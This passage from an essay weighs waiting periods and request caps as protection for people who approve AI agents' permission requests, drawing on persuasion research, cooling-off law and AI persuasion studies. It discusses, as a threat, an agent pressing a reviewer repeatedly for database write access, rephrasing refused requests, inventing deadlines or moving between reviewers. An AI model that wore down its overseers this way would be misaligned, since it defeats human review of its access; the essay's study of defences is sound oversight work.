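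Newark and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of refusing. They asked people to remember turning down a favour and imagine hearing another request from the same person. These people rated the discomfort of refusing again at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while people who imagined being the one asking estimated it at only 2.7. The psychologists also suggest that Cialdini's students behaved differently because repeating almost the same request can seem rude, and rudeness makes it easier to refuse.

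That explanation fits both results, though no experiment here compared the two kinds of repetition directly. If it is right, a refused agent gains little by repeating a request and more by asking for something that looks new, such as permission to run a script. This is another reason for a contact cap to count requests by their goal.

Who asks also seems to matter. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), researchers asked people to answer 50 questions, a number meant to be too high, and a different organisation then asked them to answer 30. Only 22% agreed to the second request, compared with 33% of people who had heard no earlier request and 52% of those who had first agreed to a small one. The refusal carried over to the new organisation, probably because nobody had made a concession that called for one in return. An agent that handed its smaller request to a second agent might therefore do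 worse with the same reviewer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a different reviewer, who has refused nothing.

Some persuaders ask people why they refused and then argue with the reason. Franklin Boster and colleagues (2009) asked passers-by to watch a bicycle for ten minutes. About 40% agreed straight away. The experimenter asked the others why not and answered their objections, and the total rose to 60%, so about a third of those who first refused then agreed. The samples were small, and the difference could be due to chance. The technique deserves a larger test, because a language model can answer objections for as long as anyone keeps giving them.

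### Haste, anger and a pause

Urgency differs from the guilt and politeness in these experiments because a real deadline gets more pressing as it approaches. If the invoices go out in a week and the rule requires one day's wait, the reviewer will feel slightly more urgency after the wait than before. If they go out at six and the wait lasts until morning, the company will have either missed the run or sent 340 wrong invoices by the time the wait ends. Delay relieves urgency only when the deadline was false or the company can tolerate missing it.

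Feelings are easier to wait out. Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject low offers because they resent them, even though accepting would leave them richer. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) found that players who answered immediately accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while players who waited about ten minutes accepted 60% to 80%.

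Other pauses have had less effect. Ronald Bosman and colleagues (2001) found that a one-hour wait had no clear effect. Jörg Oechssler and colleagues (2015) tested a 24-hour wait in a large online experiment. It reduced rejections when people bargained over lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they bargained over cash. So a pause can cool people down, but not always, and a longer pause is not reliably better.

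Cooling down led people to accept offers in these games, and haste can lead them to refuse. Matthias Sutter and colleagues (2003) found that players under time pressure rejected more offers, although the difference disappeared with practice. A rushed person seems to give whichever answer comes most readily, which in the ultimatum game is an angry no. For a developer who has approved a hundred prompts that week, it is more likely to be yes. A wait would then help the developer refuse, and it might also lead a reviewer who had refused out of irritation to approve a sensible repair.

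Some of the best evidence that a wait of days can prevent irreversible acts comes from gun laws. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared US states before and after changes to their handgun waiting periods since 1970, and estimated that a wait reduces gun homicides by about 17%. They also studied a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states that had none, and the results again suggested that waiting periods reduce gun homicides. States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in other ways, and the researchers could only partly adjust for these differences.

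Handgun purchases are also the most favourable case for a delay. The urgency comes from the buyer's own anger or despair, which often passes within days, and no salesman spends those days trying to revive it. The study is much weaker evidence about a wait in which somebody keeps asking.

### Does resistance run out?

The idea behind attrition is that each refusal makes the next one harder. For about fifteen years, psychology seemed to have a good explanation. Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998) proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, and they called the state of having used it up ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, while others had to resist them and eat radishes. The students then worked on a puzzle that had no solution. Those who had eaten radishes gave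 up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who had eaten biscuits.

Bob Fennis, Loes Janssen and Kathleen Vohs (2009) extended the idea to persuasion. They reported that answering a first series of questions used up people's self-control and so made them more likely to agree to a charitable request. On this view, a persistent agent gets its way because refusing is tiring. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of depletion and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

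Much of that effect disappeared when laboratories agreed on a procedure in advance and published the results whatever they were. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues reported on 23 laboratories that tested 2,141 people. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Baumeister and Vohs objected that the tiring task, spotting certain uses of the letter "e" on a screen, required little self-control because participants had no established habit to override.

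Vohs and colleagues (2021) then ran a replication that tried to meet such objections. Its 36 laboratories, which could choose between two procedures, tested 3,531 people and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, again indistinguishable from zero. Some smaller effect may exist, and looser analyses of the same data found weak signs of one. But a few minutes of self-control clearly does not weaken people as much as the early experiments suggested, and an argument for protecting overseers should not depend on this effect.

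The failed replications did not test another kind of fatigue, the decline in attention during a dull task. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour, and regular breaks prevented this decline. Reviewing permission prompts is much more like Mackworth's task than like resisting biscuits. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, and declining attention could explain this without any loss of willpower.

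People who believe in decision fatigue often cite a study of parole hearings. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wore the judges down until they preferred the easier option of leaving things as they were.

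Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) pointed out that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show how sensible planning could produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with more refusals. Tiredness may still contribute, but it can't plausibly explain a fall as large as 65% to almost nothing.

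Even if the original interpretation were correct, it would show that tiredness led the judges to refuse. A tired reviewer may give whichever answer takes less effort. Fatigue therefore helps the agent if approval takes one click and a refusal needs a written explanation, but it protects the database if unanswered requests lapse. An employer can change which answer is easier without knowing which theory of fatigue is right.

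### How long persuasion by AI systems lasts

An agent can also win approval by changing what the reviewer believes. Several research teams have tested how long such changes last by contacting people again later.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a language model that was trying to persuade them. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained.

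Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tracked people's views for longer. They compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. When 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

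The same team also tested the effect on a decision, as well as on an opinion. People who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something neutral. When participants faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect. The original donations had already gone to the charity, and in the same way an approval stands after the reason for giving it has faded.

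The effect of AI persuasion fades, but slowly compared with the cooling-off periods in consumer law. If 40% of an effect remains after 30 days, and it shrinks by the same proportion every day, then about 91% remains after three days. The effect could fade faster at first, since neither team measured opinions in the first few days. But fading alone would remove most of the effect in three days only if most of the month's loss happened that early.

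Shorter follow-ups point the same way:

- **Three weeks.** Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101, so about 60% remained.
- **Two weeks, moral judgements.** Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found no significant fading among the 47 people who returned.
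- **Two weeks, self-assessment.** *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that those who had an AI-led reflective conversation gained more in intellectual humility, on average, than a comparison group did, and that the difference was the same size two weeks later.

The study of moral judgements has the most striking result, but also the least secure. Its chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act as very immoral and for strictness when they had rated it as only slightly immoral. In the strict group, the average rating on the nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, even if nobody argues. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out, though the ratings in their control condition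 started near the middle of the scale and so had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which the influence of other people's opinions wore off within about three days. If that difference is real, a cooling-off period designed for pressure from people could be too short for pressure from an AI system.

### Whether AI persuasion builds up

These experiments followed people after a single conversation or a brief series. But a reviewer might work with the same agent every day, so small influences could add up. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot for several months. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

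After eight weeks of hidden influence, participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys gave no sign that the hidden influence was growing.

This is reassuring about a chatbot that occasionally slips in an opinion, but it is a weak test of persistence. Only 60% of the participants in the hidden persuasion group had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. Those whom the chatbot was steering towards the policy averaged about three such conversations, and those it was steering away averaged about two. An agent that needs write access does not have to wait for the subject to come up, because asking for permission is part of its job, so its requests are closer to the open conversation than to the hidden persuasion.

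There is little other evidence on whether pressure builds up. *Talk2AI* (2026), which introduces a collection of repeated conversations between people and AI systems, notes that research on AI persuasion often measures attitude change only once, at the end. More such collections could show whether a second or tenth conversation adds to the effect of the first, replaces it or provokes resistance.

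The experiments suggest using a wait to check the persuader's factual claims. In the 2026 contest between AI systems and human experts, the systems were more persuasive largely because they made more factual claims. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay. When the researchers limited one system to about 55 words per message and a human writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People were also bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

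A reviewer will probably still believe most of an agent's message after a night away from it, but may not after an hour spent checking three of its claims against the logs. The benefit then comes from checking, and a wait helps by making time for it. Limiting the length of the agent's messages could also help, because there would be fewer claims to check. The experiment changed speed and length together, however, so it is unclear which mattered more.

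### The arithmetic of asking again

Persistence can work even if no single request becomes more persuasive. If a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of approving each bad request, the chance of refusing 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agent therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approval, as mentioned earlier.

Real decisions are rarely independent. If p₁ is the chance of approval at the first request, p₂ the chance at the second after one refusal, and so on, the chance of at least one yes in *n* requests is

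1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The result depends heavily on how each refusal affects the next decision. In each example below, the chance of a yes starts at 5%.

| What happens after a refusal | At least one yes in 10 requests | At least one yes in 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40% | 64% |
| The chance of a yes falls by a fifth each time | 20% | 22% |
| The chance of a yes rises by one percentage point each time | 63% | 96% |
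| One reviewer in ten approves half of all requests, the others none | 10% | 10% |

If each refusal makes the person less likely to agree next time, the agent soon gains almost nothing by continuing to ask. When the chance of agreement falls by a fifth each time, even an endless series of requests would succeed less than 23% of the time. If each refusal makes the person more likely to agree next time, ten requests are about as likely to succeed as twenty independent ones.

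The last row shows why an average can mislead. If a few careless reviewers account for all the approvals, a company might measure a 5% approval rate and wrongly fear that persistence will wear everyone down. An agent assigned to a careful reviewer would never succeed, however often it asked, but an agent that could move between reviewers would soon find a careless one. Training the careless reviewers and keeping each task with one person would help that company more than a waiting period.

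In the favour experiments, some people hardened after refusing a first request and others softened. Students who refused the museum hardly ever agreed to the zoo, perhaps partly because those left to ask were the least willing. Strangers who refused the questionnaire often agreed to post the letter. Principles can also harden a refusal. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers at a supermarket to sign a petition against parking spaces for disabled people. Of those asked only to sign, 37.5% did, compared with 12.5% of those who had first refused to collect signatures. Refusing the bigger request may have given them time to notice what they were being asked to support. A reviewer who thinks a request is improper, and not merely inconvenient, may likewise become harder to persuade.

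Automated checks can also give way under repeated pressure. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, now an old model, on medical decisions. After the model answered correctly, the researchers repeated the same pressure for ten turns without adding new information. Plain disagreement changed its answer in 22.7% of cases, but usually for only about one turn. Insisting on a particular wrong answer changed it less often, but those changes lasted longer. The first change typically came around the fourth to sixth turn. Even a brief change would be enough for an agent that needed only one approval. If checks on agents behave similarly, Claude Code's rule of involving the user after three blocked actions in a row would normally end such a series sooner.

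A wait can lower the chance of approval by giving the reviewer time to recover between requests, or by reducing the number of requests. Suppose the chance of a yes starts at 5%, rises by one percentage point with each request in an afternoon, and returns to 5% overnight. Twenty requests in one afternoon would have a 96% chance of getting at least one yes. Spread over twenty days, they would have a 64% chance, which is better but still not safe. If the company allowed one request and no further contact until the reviewer had decided, the chance would stay at 5%.

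## Do people change course when they get a second chance?

A sale can stand even after the pressure has faded, because a buyer with a right to cancel still has to use it. Surveys since the 1960s have found that very few buyers do. But when British car dealers had to wait two days before selling GAP insurance, they sold about a fifth fewer policies than the regulator estimates they otherwise would have. These figures measure different things, but together with a small Australian experiment they suggest that what happens if the buyer does nothing can matter more than how long the buyer has to think.

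### How rarely buyers cancel

In 1969 the *Yale Law Journal* published a study of a Connecticut law that gave buyers one day to cancel. Sovern reports that only seven dealers said any customer had used the right, and only two of those said it had happened more than three times. The researchers thought one day was too short because most buyers reconsider only once the goods arrive, and sellers had good reason to wait until the customer could no longer cancel before delivering. But they doubted that three days would make much difference.

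The FTC sponsored two surveys in 1981, seven years after its three-day rule took effect. In one, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, of whom 16% had bought from a door-to-door seller in the past year, 31% at a sales party and 12% from a salesperson at work. The rule covered these purchases, but none of the buyers had used the right to cancel.

Few buyers seem to have wanted to cancel. The survey found only 28 dissatisfied buyers, and just seven people said they were dissatisfied before the product arrived. About four-fifths of buyers received their purchase after the three-day cooling-off period ended, so they would have had to cancel before seeing it. Not knowing about the right to cancel probably explains less, because 80% said they had learned of it before they agreed to buy.

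For the other survey, researchers interviewed 112 executives of companies involved in door-to-door selling. The 100 who gave estimates put cancellations within three days at an average of 0.3% of all contracts. But among the 47 who knew of any cancellations, the average rate was 6%, and seven reported rates of 20% or more. Large companies with few cancellations presumably pulled the overall figure down. The overall figure may also be too low, because about a third of the executives either didn't know whether customers had cancelled or left cancellations to their distributors.

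Sovern's own 2010 survey had similar results. His assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Most were home improvement contractors and the rest were gyms, because pure door-to-door sellers had become rare. Of those giving notice, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more.

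For comparison, American shops took back goods worth almost 9% of their sales in 2012. Those returns include unwanted gifts and some fraud, and a shopper who returns a jacket has usually tried it on. Even so, they show that people reverse purchases when they have the product and know how to return it.

Buyers cancelled more often when the seller told them aloud about the right to cancel. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about it. Sovern suggests that some buyers don't read the notice, and that hearing about the right from the seller makes backing out feel acceptable. One business avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

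Sellers chose whether to mention the right to cancel, so the comparison does not prove that mentioning it caused the difference. A contractor who is relaxed about cancellations may be both more likely to mention the right and easier to cancel on. Cancellation was uncommon even when sellers did mention it, with only 14% of those sellers reporting that at least 5% of their buyers cancelled.

### What happened to GAP insurance

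The FCA evaluated its two-day wait three years after introducing it. Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, collected sales records from 41 insurers and distributors for the two years before the rule and the two years after.

Simply comparing GAP insurance sales before and after the rule would have been misleading, because sales would probably have grown without the rule, and this growth could have hidden its effect. The value of finance for new cars rose from £7.8 billion in 2010 to £19.1 billion in 2017, and people who borrow to buy a car have more reason to insure against owing more than the car is worth.

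The economists therefore compared GAP insurance with cover for repairs to tyres and alloy wheels, which is also sold alongside cars but was not affected by the rule. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which assumes that sales of the two products would have followed the same trend without the rule. Suppose wheel cover sales rose from 100 to 110 while GAP sales fell from 100 to 90. The economists would assume that GAP sales would also have reached 110 without the rule, and estimate that the rule had reduced them by about 18%.

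Based on the actual figures, dealers' GAP sales were an estimated 16% to 23% lower than they would have been without the rule. The share of customers who shopped around more than doubled. Most of the other results fell well short of the FCA's forecasts.

| Outcome | Forecast | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers' GAP sales | Up to 32.5% lower | 16% to 23% lower |
| Independent sellers' share of GAP sales | Up to 40% | 8%, up from 6% |
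| Dealers' prices | Up to 17% lower | 2% to 3% lower |
| Yearly benefit to customers | £31–54 million | £26–28 million |

The price estimate comes from the FCA's summary of the evaluation. The benefit was still larger than the cost to firms, which was £5 million to £8 million at the start and about £1 million a year afterwards.

The comparison with wheel cover may exaggerate the fall in GAP sales. Dealers who could no longer complete a GAP sale on the day might have pushed wheel cover instead, and the rule would then have raised wheel cover sales. The economists judged that the rule had not affected wheel cover, but this risk arises whenever a rule restricts one product and the same salesperson can offer another.

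Most of the lost sales disappeared rather than moving to independent sellers. Suppose that without the rule, dealers would have sold 100 policies and independent sellers would have kept their 6% share of the market, or about six policies. With the rule, dealers sold 77 to 84, and independent sellers' 8% share came to about seven. So at most about one of the 16 to 23 lost sales moved to an independent seller.

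The FCA had expected the opposite, forecasting that 22.5% of dealers' customers would switch to another seller and only 10% would buy nothing. It based this partly on a customer survey. Brauner and colleagues concluded that many people want such a product only because a seller has brought it up. Given time and information, they are more likely to drop the idea than to look for a better version.

According to the evaluation, some customers decided not to buy after thinking about it. Others may have meant to come back but forgotten, as some firms had warned. Sales figures alone cannot distinguish between these two groups.

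GAP insurance also allows a rough comparison of the two remedies. Few buyers had used their right to cancel, which lasted at least 14 days, but the rule with the two-day wait cut sales by about a fifth.

### Was it the wait or the information?

The two-day wait began on 1 September 2015, the same day dealers had to start giving customers written information about GAP insurance, so the evaluation measures the combined effect of both. Customers may have needed the two days, or they may only have needed to learn that the insurance was optional and that other companies sold it.

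An Australian experiment suggests that information alone can have a large effect. *Slowing down to add it up* (Watkins, Breckenridge and colleagues, 2021) tested a short government statement about add-on insurance on a nationally representative sample of 6,243 people. The statement emphasised at the top that the insurance was not compulsory, then listed questions about whether it was a good deal, whether another provider had a better one, and whether the customer needed and understood it. Among people who received the statement, 29% bought the insurance, compared with 38% of those who did not.

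That is a fall of about 24%, slightly more than the top of the range estimated for GAP insurance. Information could therefore account for most of the British result. But the Australian figure comes from an experiment, and the team called for research in real-world settings. A person in a showroom may ignore a document while a salesperson is talking, and the wait might give them a chance to read it.

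The Australian team tried several designs, which varied in colours and symbols and sometimes showed what share of premiums insurers paid out. All worked about equally well. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the statement gave people "permission" to decline by reminding them that the law did not require them to buy. Sovern offers a similar explanation for why buyers cancel more often when the seller mentions the right to cancel. In both cases, people may have known they could say no but felt more comfortable doing so once someone told them.

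A regulator could separate the effect of the information from the effect of the wait by giving every customer the same information and making only half of them wait. Without such a trial, the GAP evaluation is good evidence for combining information with a wait, but weaker evidence for a wait on its own.

### What happens when people do nothing

Harrison's proposal for opt-in confirmation came with an experiment that he and Josh Newton ran at Deakin University. WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report by Australian community legal centres on uninvited selling, describes the experiment. The researchers offered 759 people a choice between $2 immediately and $1 plus a chance to win $25. They randomly divided the 240 people who chose the gamble into four groups of 60.

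| Group | What participants had to do within 48 hours | Share who kept the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 100% |
| Right to cancel | Make contact if they wanted the $2 instead | 100% |
| Opt-in, no reminder | Email to confirm the gamble, or receive $2 | 0% |
| Opt-in, with a reminder | Confirm when an email asked them to, or receive $2 | 30% |

Everyone in the table had made the same choice, and the last three groups had the same 48 hours to reconsider. All 60 people kept the gamble when silence meant keeping it, but all 60 lost it when silence meant losing it, unless they received a reminder.

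The published accounts conflict on what the 30% did. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016), a brief from the group that commissioned the experiment, interprets the figure as the share who switched to the $2 when prompted, and concludes that those people considered the $2 the better option. WEstjustice describes the 30% as people who actively confirmed the gamble. Harrison also wrote that about 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in, which fits WEstjustice's version better. If WEstjustice is right, the experiment gives no evidence that people were stuck with something they had come to dislike.

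The experiment therefore shows that a default can have a strong effect, but not that opt-in confirmation corrects mistakes. The participants had chosen between two small rewards. No salesperson had pressed them, and they had no obvious reason for regret. Under the opt-in rule, even with a reminder, 70% lost the option they had freely chosen.

The stakes were also tiny. A gamble that costs one dollar may not be worth an email, whatever the default is. WEstjustice acknowledges this and recommends a limited trial in the sale of solar panels, where buyers have more to lose and the legal centres had seen many complaints. The groups were also small. If 1% of people normally cancel, there is a more than even chance that nobody in a group of 60 would, so the result is compatible with the low but nonzero rates that sellers reported to Sovern.

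British dealers kept about four-fifths of their GAP sales. The insurance mattered more to customers than a dollar did, and dealers could approach them again after two days. The British result is a better guide to what happens when a seller may follow up after a wait. The Deakin experiment is closer to Harrison's stricter proposal, which requires the customer to make contact unprompted, but it overstates how many worthwhile sales such a rule would stop.

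### Why people stay with a decision

Inertia is the simplest of the earlier explanations, since a mildly unhappy buyer can keep putting off cancelling. Of the 28 dissatisfied buyers in the FTC's consumer survey, most did nothing. When the researchers asked why, 63% said they were not that dissatisfied and 19% said it was too much trouble. The sample is very small, but the reasons are ordinary.

Ownership may make inertia worse. Sovern describes an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which people were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, but only 10% of those given chocolate swapped it for a mug. Those shares would have been about equal if ownership made no difference, so people seemed to value whatever they already had.

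This effect might be weaker during a cooling-off period if the buyer is still waiting for delivery. But Sankar Sen and Eric Johnson (1997) found that merely giving people a coupon for a restaurant made them prefer that restaurant, and a signed contract may work in the same way. People also tend to underestimate how attached they will become, so a buyer who signs thinking they can always cancel may misjudge how they will feel two days later.

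A desire for consistency can affect how people use time to think. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens argued that people tend to discard evidence against their decisions because it conflicts with their belief that they are smart. A buyer with three days to reflect may spend them looking for reasons to be happy with the purchase.

Politeness can also keep buyers from cancelling after the sales visit. In the FTC's survey, 27% of the dissatisfied buyers said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson. Buyers can avoid an awkward conversation by letting the cancellation period run out. A cancel button on a website removes some of the awkwardness, because the buyer does not have to explain the decision to anyone.

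These causes affect overseers differently than buyers. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's request doesn't acquire anything they could become attached to, but revoking the approval still means admitting a mistake, perhaps in front of a manager.

A right to cancel might strengthen people's commitment to a contract. Sovern cites a 2012 paper by Sven Hoeppner on the unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection, whose subtitle includes surprise, reciprocation and consistency. The right may make signing feel harmless, so a householder who would have refused a final contract agrees to a reversible one, perhaps partly to repay the salesperson's trouble. They may then keep the contract to stay consistent with having signed it.

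Some sellers appear to count on this. Harrison said in The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016) that salespeople are trained to use the cooling-off period, because people who sign on the night are less likely to change their minds. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling off doesn’t work*, Gerard Brody, then the centre's head, called the right to cancel "false reassurance" that helps staff close a sale. Neither gave figures for how many people the tactic persuades. If it persuades more people to sign than later cancel, the right does more harm than good.

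### A worked example

Invented numbers show how the same buyer, with the same doubts, can end up with different outcomes under the two rules. Suppose a product costs 100 and is worth 60 to the buyer. The salesperson's pressure makes it seem worth 80 more, and this extra amount halves every day. After *t* days, the product seems worth

60 + 80 × (½)ᵗ.

| Days after signing | How much the product seems worth | Apparent gain from cancelling |
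|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | −40 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 65 | 35 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The buyer signs at a price of 100 because the product seems worth 140. By the third day it seems worth only 70, so cancelling for a full refund would leave the buyer 30 better off. But if the form, the awkwardness and the admission of a mistake together feel as bad as losing 35, the buyer keeps the product. If the sale instead goes through only when the buyer confirms it on the third day, the buyer won't confirm, because the product now seems worth less than its price.

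A longer right to cancel would help this buyer, because the gain first exceeds the cost on the fifth day. But the gain never exceeds 40, so if cancelling felt like a cost of 45, no cooling-off period would be long enough. Making it easier to cancel can achieve more than adding days. If the cost fell from 35 to 25, the buyer would cancel on the third day.

Opt-in confirmation can also stop a good purchase. Suppose a product costs 100 and is really worth 120 to the buyer, but on the third day it seems worth 130, a gain of 30. If confirming feels as bad as losing 35, the buyer lets the sale lapse and misses out on the real gain of 20. Under a right to cancel, the same buyer would have kept the product by doing nothing.

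The example also depends on how quickly the pressure fades. If it faded as slowly as the AI persuasion discussed earlier might, with about 91% left after three days, the bad product would still seem worth about 133, and the buyer would confirm the purchase. A different default helps only people who have changed their minds but would not act on it.

A salesperson who phoned on the third day and added another 80 would have much the same effect. The product would then seem worth 150, more than when the buyer first signed.

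### The defence that sellers behaved better

Few cancellations could also mean that the right to cancel deterred sellers from pressuring people, as its supporters hoped. Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that consumers had not used the FTC's rule because they were overwhelmingly satisfied with their purchases. The FTC's own survey supports his claim that they were satisfied, since 78% of buyers said they were very satisfied.

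The rule may not have caused the high satisfaction. Of the executives who knew what their companies did before the rule took effect, 81% said customers could already cancel, usually for more than three days, so the rule changed little for those companies.

Witnesses at the FTC's 1971 hearings offered complaint figures as evidence of deterrence. Besides the reports from Maryland and Wisconsin, a professor in Massachusetts passed on an official's remark that complaints about home sellers had virtually stopped since the state adopted its law. A witness from Utah said many disreputable dealers had left the state, closed or improved their methods. Like the earlier reports, these were supporters' impressions, and most did not include complaint counts from before and after the laws took effect.

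In Michigan, by contrast, most of the buyers who complained had missed their chance to cancel. The state already had a cooling-off law when its consumer council received the 68 complaints about door-to-door sales mentioned earlier, but only seven of those customers had asked to cancel within three business days. The complaints understate how often buyers used the right, because people who cancelled successfully had no reason to complain. They do show that sellers were still giving people cause for complaint despite the law.

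The industry still relies on complaint figures. Anne Whitehouse, who led an Australian body for face-to-face sales companies, told The New Daily in 2016 that complaints about door-to-door sales came to 0.0004%, or about four in 10,000. Four in 10,000 is 0.04%, 100 times the percentage she gave. Neither figure includes unhappy buyers who never complained, and the politeness that stops some buyers from cancelling may also stop them from complaining.

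Asking buyers directly is a better test. Australia gives people ten business days to cancel after an uninvited sale, so any deterrent effect should have had time to appear. *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, from Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, reports a survey in which about 40% of people who had bought something this way in the past two years had regretted a purchase. Two-thirds of respondents had felt pressured when sellers contacted them without permission.

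This is strong evidence that the right has not solved the problem of high-pressure selling, at least in Australia. It is less clear how well the right would work if sellers obeyed the rules, because buyers reported that only 63% of salespeople had told them about it. Some buyers may also have regretted their purchase only after the ten days had passed, when a solar panel failed or the first finance bill arrived.

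In July 2026 the ACCC recommended replacing the cooling-off period with an opt-in rule. Under that rule, the seller could not process payment until the buyer had confirmed the sale outside the sales conversation. The ACCC also wants a review within two years of the change. Energy Consumers Australia said in its *Statement in response to ACCC unsolicited selling and lead generation report* (2026) that it was disappointed the regulator had not recommended a complete ban.

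WEstjustice argued that an opt-in rule protects buyers even if the salesperson breaks the law, because a salesperson who lies about the buyer's rights still can't complete the sale on the spot. This is an important advantage over a right that depends on the seller to explain it. But a seller who ignores today's rules might also coach the buyer through the confirmation or submit it for them. The protection is stronger if the buyer has to confirm with someone other than the seller, such as a bank, before any money is transferred.

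## Could a waiting rule protect the overseers of AI systems?

The best argument for using waiting rules with AI agents is that nobody has to judge whether an agent's message is manipulative. Suppose the billing company made every request for write access to its production database wait a day. The type of permission requested would trigger the wait, whatever the agent wrote in support of it. The rule would protect a reviewer too tired to notice pressure just as much as an alert one, and a more persuasive message would not get a faster answer.

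Software could enforce this wait, as it could a cap on requests, without interpreting anyone's wording. It would only have to recognise that a request would change who can write to the database, which is a setting it can read. The wait would delay an honest agent by a day, but a dishonest agent would gain nothing by inventing a deadline, because it couldn't get access by six o'clock whatever it claimed.

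Someone still has to choose which permissions should require a wait. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), Singapore's framework for AI agents has four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. A company could draw up its list of compulsory waits in the same way. Deciding what counts as high-stakes takes judgement, but people can make that judgement in advance, when no agent is waiting for an answer.

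### The nearest proposals

No published trial appears to have tested a compulsory wait for people who oversee AI agents. The closest proposal comes from work on fraud. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that companies should protect the decision itself, because people are only slightly better than chance at spotting deepfakes. In January 2024, for example, a finance employee in Hong Kong was deceived by deepfakes of several colleagues on a video call and authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million).

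Ashraf proposes a pause of at least five minutes before anyone begins to authorise a high-value request, however urgent it seems. Staff would then verify the request through a previously saved contact method, and two authorised people would each have to check and approve it. The value of the request triggers the pause, so even an employee who suspects nothing has to wait.

Ashraf predicts that companies with such a pause will fall for these frauds less often, but has not tested the prediction. The five-minute length is based on a general theory that people under time pressure decide automatically and need a break to start deliberating. The theory doesn't specify how long the break should be, and the bargaining experiments described earlier gave mixed results for pauses of ten minutes, an hour and a day.

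A short pause works against impersonation because one phone call can expose it. The billing agent is the company's own agent, so a call would confirm its identity but would not show whether the repair is sound. Checking the 340 corrections against the logs could take hours, so the billing company would need a longer wait.

Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar called "action gating", in which the agent cannot take a consequential step until someone has explicitly verified it. They also suggest having a second person review such steps. But their main list of remedies includes no minimum time, so a hurried reviewer could approve a step in seconds.

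### Pauses in AI-assisted decisions

Researchers have tested a much shorter wait on people who take advice from AI systems. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed pictures of meals to 199 online participants. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Most had help from a simulated AI system, which was sometimes wrong.

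In one version, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and its suggestion appeared only after 30 seconds. Another version hid the suggestion until participants clicked to see it. A third made them choose an answer first, then showed the suggestion and let them change their answer. Taken together, these three designs made participants less likely to rely on wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

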